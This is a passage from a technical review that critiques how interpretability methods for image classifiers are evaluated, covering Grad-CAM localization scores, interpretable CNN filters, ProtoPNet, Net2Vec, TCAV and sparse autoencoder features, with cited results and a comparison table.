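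The last row is the researchers' own method, which starts with a probability of 1 at the class score and passes it down through the layers. Each unit divides its share among the units below it in proportion to their activation times the connecting weight, ignoring negative weights. The contrastive version subtracts the map for "not elephant" from the map for "elephant", which removes areas that support both.

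Another common test draws a box around the highlighted region and counts it as correct if its IoU with the object's true box is at least 0.5. On ImageNet, the contrastive method had an error of 57.0% on this test, compared with 38.7% for the version without the subtraction. Zhang, Lin and colleagues explain that the contrastive map usually marks only the most distinctive part of an object. This is enough for a hit in the pointing game but too little for a good box.

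### What localization scores leave out

Box scores can also mix classification accuracy with localization accuracy. In the original evaluation of Grad-CAM, a prediction counted as correct only if both the class and the box were right. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a top-1 localization error of 56.51% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and 57.20% for CAM on a modified version of the network. The modified network also misclassified more images (33.40% compared with 30.38%). Among the images that each network classified correctly, the box was right for 64.3% with CAM and 62.5% with Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM's small lead came from the better classifier rather than from better heatmaps.

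*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) criticises this score for the same reason and instead measures localization with the correct class given. Of the methods it compared, CAM had the best average, at 64.5%, although most of the others were designed to improve on CAM. An earlier version of this work, *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), points out that researchers had used images with known object positions to choose these methods' settings, even though the methods are supposed to learn where objects are from class labels alone. When Choe and colleagues trained a localizer directly on such images, it did better than any of the existing methods.

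Much of the later work tries to make heatmaps cover more of the object, because CAM tends to mark small, distinctive portions, as *CAM Back Again* (2024) notes. *Region-CAM* (2025), which uses the 2014 network VGG16, continues in this direction. Its top-1 localization accuracy on ImageNet is 51.7%, higher than that of Grad-CAM and two other methods. This is progress in finding objects, but it may not be progress in explaining a network's decisions. For example, if a network recognises dogs by their heads, an accurate heatmap marks only the head. If the head fills a fifth of the dog's bounding box, the IoU is 0.2 and the heatmap counts as a failure.

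The pointing game has a similar problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues show one failure in which the heatmap for "sink" peaked on a faucet, which they attribute to faucets and sinks often appearing together. If the network does recognise sinks by their faucets, the heatmap is a correct explanation, but the game scores it as a miss. They also use such cases to learn about a network. In a classifier trained on about 18,000 tags, the heatmap for "father" concentrated on the child, which suggests that the classifier relies on a child's presence to recognise a father.

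A hit does not show why the model made its decision either. A heatmap for "lamp" that peaks on a lampshade would peak in the same place whether the model relied on the shade's outline, brightness or fabric. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says more generally that pixel-level maps do not relate a prediction to abstract concepts such as "glass" or "paper".

A heatmap can highlight an object even when the network gives that object's class almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, a probability of about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They present this as robustness to altered images, which it is if the goal is to locate the dog. But it also means that we cannot infer from a well-placed heatmap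 that the network recognised the object.

Selvaraju and colleagues also changed the pointing game to test whether heatmaps can be used to reject a class that is absent. They computed maps for the network's top five predictions and counted a class as rejected if its map's maximum was low. On a GoogLeNet fine-tuned on COCO, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% under this rule and the contrastive method scored 60.30%. Under the original rule, CAM, which should peak at the same point as Grad-CAM in this network, had scored 12 points lower than the contrastive method. The ranking of two heatmap methods thus depends on whether the test includes absent classes, just as the ranking of two names for a unit can depend on whether the score counts false alarms.

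Covering patches of the image tests more directly whether the marked area matters. Selvaraju and colleagues measured how much the class score changed when they covered each patch, and compared these changes with the heatmap. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. Grad-CAM did better than the earlier methods, but the agreement was weak.

Their most convincing use of a heatmap combined it with other evidence. They trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images of each, and its test accuracy was 82%. The heatmaps marked faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network relied on gender but could also have meant that it relied on caps or make-up. The training data and the network's errors supported gender as the explanation: 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the network misclassified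 several female doctors and male nurses. Retraining supported it too. The researchers added more female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same, and the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

### Training a filter to mark one part

Researchers can train a unit to respond to something easy to name, instead of asking afterwards what it responds to. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) try to make each filter in the top convolutional layers represent one part of one kind of animal, such as a cat's head. They do this without part labels, by adding a term to the training loss that compares a filter's activation map with a set of templates.

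For an $n\times n$ map there are $n^2$ positive templates, one for each position where the part might be. A template has its highest value at that position and falls off around it:

$$t_{ij}=\tau\,\max\Bigl(1-\frac{4\,d_{ij}}{n},\;-1\Bigr)$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from the chosen position, and $\tau$ is a positive constant. A single negative template, equal to $-\tau$ everywhere, represents the absence of the part. The loss is the negative mutual information between the filter's maps and the templates. It is low if each map fits one template clearly and the others badly. Minimizing it pushes the filter to fire on only one category, and at only one place in each image of that category.

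The network also uses the template as a mask. It finds the highest value in the activation map, multiplies the map by the template centred there, and sets negative results to zero. On a 14 × 14 map, only positions within three steps of the peak can keep a nonzero value, at most 25 of the 196.

Zhang, Wu and Zhu assume that a pattern which appears once per object is more likely to be a part, and one that repeats across the object is more likely to be a texture. Because the loss does not refer to specific parts such as heads or legs, they use two measures on photographs with labelled parts to test whether the filters learn parts.

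The part-overlap score starts from the same highlighted region as Network Dissection. For each image $I$ that contains part $k$, the filter passes if the IoU of its region with the part is above 0.2. The score of filter $f$ is the share of images it passes, for whichever part gives the highest share:

$$P_f=\max_k\;\operatorname{mean}_{I}\;\mathbf 1\bigl[\mathrm{IoU}^{I}_{f,k}>0.2\bigr]$$

The location score uses only the filter's peak. It measures the distance from the peak to a landmark, such as the centre of the head, as a fraction of the image's diagonal, and then takes the standard deviation of this distance over the 100 images with the strongest activations. If a filter always marks the shoulder, its distance from the head should vary little. These are the averages for networks that each recognise one kind of animal in the Pascal VOC Part dataset:

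| Network | Part overlap, ordinary | Part overlap, with the loss | Location deviation, ordinary | Location deviation, with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 0.140 | 0.088 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 0.141 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.139 | 0.089 |

The improvement is large and appears for almost every animal, although the sheep filters of VGG-S get slightly worse on part overlap. In a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, the deviation for VGG-16 falls from about 44 pixels to 30.

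The overlap scores look better than they are. Zhang, Wu and Zhu's cutoff of 0.2 is hard to compare with Network Dissection's 0.04, although they call theirs much stricter. Network Dissection adds up pixels over the whole dataset, including photographs without the concept, whereas every image in their test contains the animal. They also merged small parts into large ones, leaving a bird with only a head, a torso, legs and a tail. If a torso fills a third of the picture, a region covering the whole picture has an IoU of 0.33 and passes. They report no score for randomly placed regions, so we do not know how much of the 0.770 to credit to the filters.

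The mask complicates the comparison further because it makes the new filters' highlighted regions compact regardless of what they respond to, while the ordinary filters have no mask. The location score avoids this problem because the mask doesn't move the peak. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), a follow-up, also compares filters in the modified layer with and without the loss, and reports that the loss reduced the deviation. This is good evidence that training with the loss makes a filter's position more consistent, but it doesn't show that the filter detects a nameable part. For example, a filter that always fires on the border between head and neck could have an excellent location score without detecting either.

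The loss has a modest effect on accuracy. For VGG-16, it lowered accuracy from 98.66% to 95.39% in single-animal networks but raised it from 89.71% to 91.60% in a six-animal network. Zhang, Wu and Zhu did not test ResNets. They conclude from pictures of the filters that the networks classify animals mostly by their heads, a claim they could have tested by ablating the head filters.

### Prototypes that look alike only to the network

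A prototype network has a different answer to the question of use, because the comparison that it displays is part of the calculation. In ProtoPNet, which *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced, the last convolutional layer describes each position of the image by a vector $z$. The network compares this vector with a set of learned vectors, the prototypes $p$, using the similarity

$$s(z,p)=\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert+\varepsilon},$$

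where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The similarity is high when the two vectors are close. The network keeps the highest value for each prototype and computes the class scores from these values. Near the end of training, it replaces each prototype with the closest vector from a training photograph of the same class. A user can then see the patch of the new photograph that matched, next to the training patch that it matched.

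These two patches were close in the network's last layer, and their closeness affected the decision. It is unclear whether the patches are alike in a way people would recognise. *This Looks Like That* states that the nearest patches to a prototype generally all show the same concept. It illustrates this with heads of black-footed albatrosses, yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers and feet of gulls. These examples are also top images, and they have the same limits as the top images of a unit.

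In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) trained ProtoPNets based on ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 to recognise 200 species of birds. They tested whether image patches that are similar to the network also look similar to people, and whether the reverse is true. Both should hold if the visual explanations mean what they seem to mean.

For the first direction, they took a photograph in which a prototype of a bird's head correctly matched the head. They then searched for a change to the pixels, of at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels, that would lower the similarity at the head and raise it at the stomach. In the examples they show, the prototype then matched the stomach with very high similarity. People cannot see the change, and the network still named the right species, so a user would see a correct prediction with an absurd explanation.

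This experiment is less damaging than it looks, because someone who searches for the worst possible change can mislead almost any network, and such changes do not occur in ordinary photographs. The second experiment is closer to everyday practice and tests a difference that could arise by accident if photographs come from different sources. The researchers saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as strongly compressed JPEG files, which leaves faint artefacts that people hardly notice. When they tested the network on uncompressed rather than compressed photographs of these species, similarities to the prototypes dropped markedly, and accuracy also dropped. So the network had partly matched the artefacts, although the display showed two birds' heads side by side.

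The artefacts coincided perfectly with half of the species, so training strongly favoured using them. Hoffmann and colleagues present most of their evidence as examples and describe their work as a call for caution. They also found that training on altered images made the prototypes more robust but reduced accuracy somewhat. Still, the JPEG experiment shows that building an explanation into the calculation does not guarantee its meaning. The patches show which images the network compared, but not which properties of those images it compared.

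Looking at pictures can't show how common such mismatches are. The bird photographs have 15 labelled landmarks each, so one could measure how often a prototype's best match falls on the same body part in new photographs, much as Zhang, Wu and Zhu did for filters. HIVE, the user-study framework described earlier, instead tests whether prototypes help people notice wrong predictions.

### One unit or a weighted combination

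A concept need not belong to any single unit. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared the best unit for a concept with the best weighted combination of all units in the same layer. They used Broden and mainly an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. First they set a threshold $T_k$ for each unit as in Network Dissection, so that each unit $k$ is either on or off at a position. They then learned one weight $w_k$ per unit and predicted the outline of the concept as the positions where

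$$\sigma\Bigl(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf 1[A_k>T_k]\Bigr)>\tfrac12.$$

The function $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. They learned the weights and chose the best single unit on one set of images, then measured IoU on another. This is more careful than Network Dissection, which chooses a unit's name and scores it on the same images.

This is the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best unit:

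| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept (IoU) | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Telling whether an image contains it (accuracy) | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Combinations of units did worse than single units mostly on concepts with very few training images or tiny objects, for which the learning went wrong. In principle, a combination should always do at least as well, because a single unit is a special case of a combination. In the fifth layer, outlining performance peaked with about 16 units for objects and about 8 for materials and parts, while colours needed 128.

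Combinations of many units score higher than single units partly because they can cover much more of an image. The 0.5% threshold limits the area a single unit can highlight, which keeps its IoU with any large concept low. This probably explains much of the result for colours, where combinations scored up to four times as high.

This study also computes IoU only over images that contain the concept. A single unit or a combination of units for "dog" is therefore not penalized for marking cats in photographs without dogs. The second task does include images without the concept, but in equal numbers to those with it, and the Monarch unit showed how good a detector can look under such conditions. The study is strong evidence that one unit misses much of a concept, but weaker evidence about false alarms.

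For many images with a dog or a train, the best unit for that concept had an IoU of exactly 0, often because its activation never reached the threshold. Fong and Vedaldi propose showing examples from every tenth of the IoU range instead of only the best ones. When they did this for "dog" and "airplane", the combination's outlines were recognisable for most examples, including weak ones, while the single unit's made sense only for the better ones.

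Single-unit scores still contain useful information. For 82% of concepts in the fifth layer, units with a higher IoU also had significantly larger weights in the combination. The best unit is usually an important contributor, but it is only part of the representation. Units also contribute to several concepts. For example, one unit responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

This fits the rotation experiment, in which random mixtures of units matched fewer concepts than the units did, because Fong and Vedaldi chose their mixtures specifically to match concepts such as "dog". They also treat the weights as coordinates of a concept, which they add and subtract. The concept nearest to "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" is "sky", but the similarity is only 0.17 on a scale where 1 is identical. They show a few such sums without reporting how often they work.

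### Testing a direction against random ones

A combination that outlines stripes well may still be irrelevant to how the network recognises zebras. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, address this with TCAV, or testing with concept activation vectors. It highlights no region at all. The user supplies example images of a concept, such as striped things, and the method proceeds as follows:

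1. Record the activations of one layer for the striped images and for a set of random images.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction $v$ that points from the random side to the striped side is the concept activation vector.
3. For each photograph $x$ of a zebra, calculate how the zebra score would change if the layer's activations $f(x)$ moved slightly in this direction: $S(x)=\nabla h(f(x))\cdot v$, where $h$ computes the zebra score from the activations.
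4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. This is the TCAV score.

Any two groups of images, even random ones, give some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. The test filtered out "dotted", which had a high score for zebras in one layer of GoogLeNet. The concepts that passed include red for fire engines and arms for dumbbells. The arms result used only 30 images per concept.

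This is a better safeguard than most methods have, but a small effect can pass it. If the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is about 4.5 standard errors above 0.5. The score also depends only on the sign of the change, so a concept that raises the zebra score slightly in every photograph scores 1. The striped images stay the same in all runs, so repetition cannot reveal a fault in them. If they all show fabrics, the direction may partly represent fabric.

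Kim and colleagues check that a direction matches its concept by sorting photographs along it and synthesizing images for it. For example, the photographs of stripes closest to the direction for "CEO" show pinstripes. Both checks rely on visual inspection, as with single units. Kim and colleagues also measure how accurately the classifier separates images it was not trained on. This tests whether the concept is present in the layer, but not whether the direction captures only that concept.

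"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" validated TCAV mainly on networks for which the right answer was roughly known. It trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom. In one training set the word always matched the picture, and in the others it was wrong with varying frequency. It then tested each network on photographs without the words, where high accuracy meant the network had learned to use the picture. The networks had recognised cabs mainly by the picture, and cucumbers sometimes by the picture and sometimes by the word. TCAV scores followed the same pattern. The test is small, with two concepts and four networks, but unlike inspecting sorted photographs, it could have contradicted the method.

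Kim and colleagues then asked 50 people to judge from heatmaps whether these networks relied more on the picture or on the word. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, so the result may not apply to Grad-CAM. Still, people could not reliably tell from these heatmaps what the networks relied on, even though the picture and the word occupied different parts of the image.

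### Sparse autoencoder features

TCAV finds directions only for concepts that the user thinks of. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without being given any concepts. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into the list of features $f(x)$, and its decoder reconstructs $x$ from the list. In its simplest form, training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i(x)|,$$

where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours lists with few active features. Nothing in this formula refers to meaning, so every feature needs a name afterwards, just as an ordinary unit does. When the input vector describes one patch of an image, as in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers can also highlight the patches where a feature is active.

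Researchers still often start naming a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. The suppression and steering experiments described earlier test whether a feature affects the model's output, but not whether its name is right. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) test the names by comparing features with labels that people have given to images. They note that existing evaluations mostly rely on indirect measures or inspection.

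Klotz and colleagues first match features to labelled concepts and then check the matches by intervention. They built two collections of synthetic image pairs, synCUB and synCOCO. The images in each pair differ in exactly one attribute. A feature labelled "red wing", for example, should change its activation between two pictures of the same bird that differ only in wing colour. These pairs prevent a feature that responds to bedside tables from being mistaken for a lamp feature, provided that the edit changed nothing else.

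In tests of sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP and DINOv2, making the list of features much longer than the original vector can make the features respond less well to the edits. Lists of moderate length gave the best results. A longer list may split a concept among several narrower features, none of which matches the label by itself. Adding features to give each a single meaning does not reliably bring them closer to concepts that people use.

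The table sets these methods beside ordinary units and shows which kinds of evidence researchers have offered for each:

| Method | Comparison with labels | Baseline | Tests with people | Changes to the image or network | Claims that rest on examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single units | IoU with outlined concepts | random mixtures of units | judging names, predicting activations | covering patches, ablation | names given from top images |
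| CAM and Grad-CAM | pointing game, boxes | image centre, random weights | predicting or checking decisions | covering patches, retraining on balanced data | robustness to altered images |
| Interpretable convolutional networks | part overlap, location deviation | ordinary networks | none in Zhang, Wu and Zhu | none in Zhang, Wu and Zhu | most filters mark heads |
| Prototype networks | none in *This Looks Like That* | compressed and uncompressed images | HIVE | pixel noise, JPEG compression | nearest patches share a concept |
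| Net2Vec | IoU and accuracy on new images | best single unit | none in Fong and Vedaldi | none in Fong and Vedaldi | arithmetic with concepts |
| TCAV | accuracy of the concept classifier | repeated runs with random images | only for the rival heatmaps | networks trained with written words | sorted and synthetic images |
| Sparse autoencoder features | matching with labelled concepts | removal of random features | clicking and describing | editing one attribute, suppression, steering | names given from top images |
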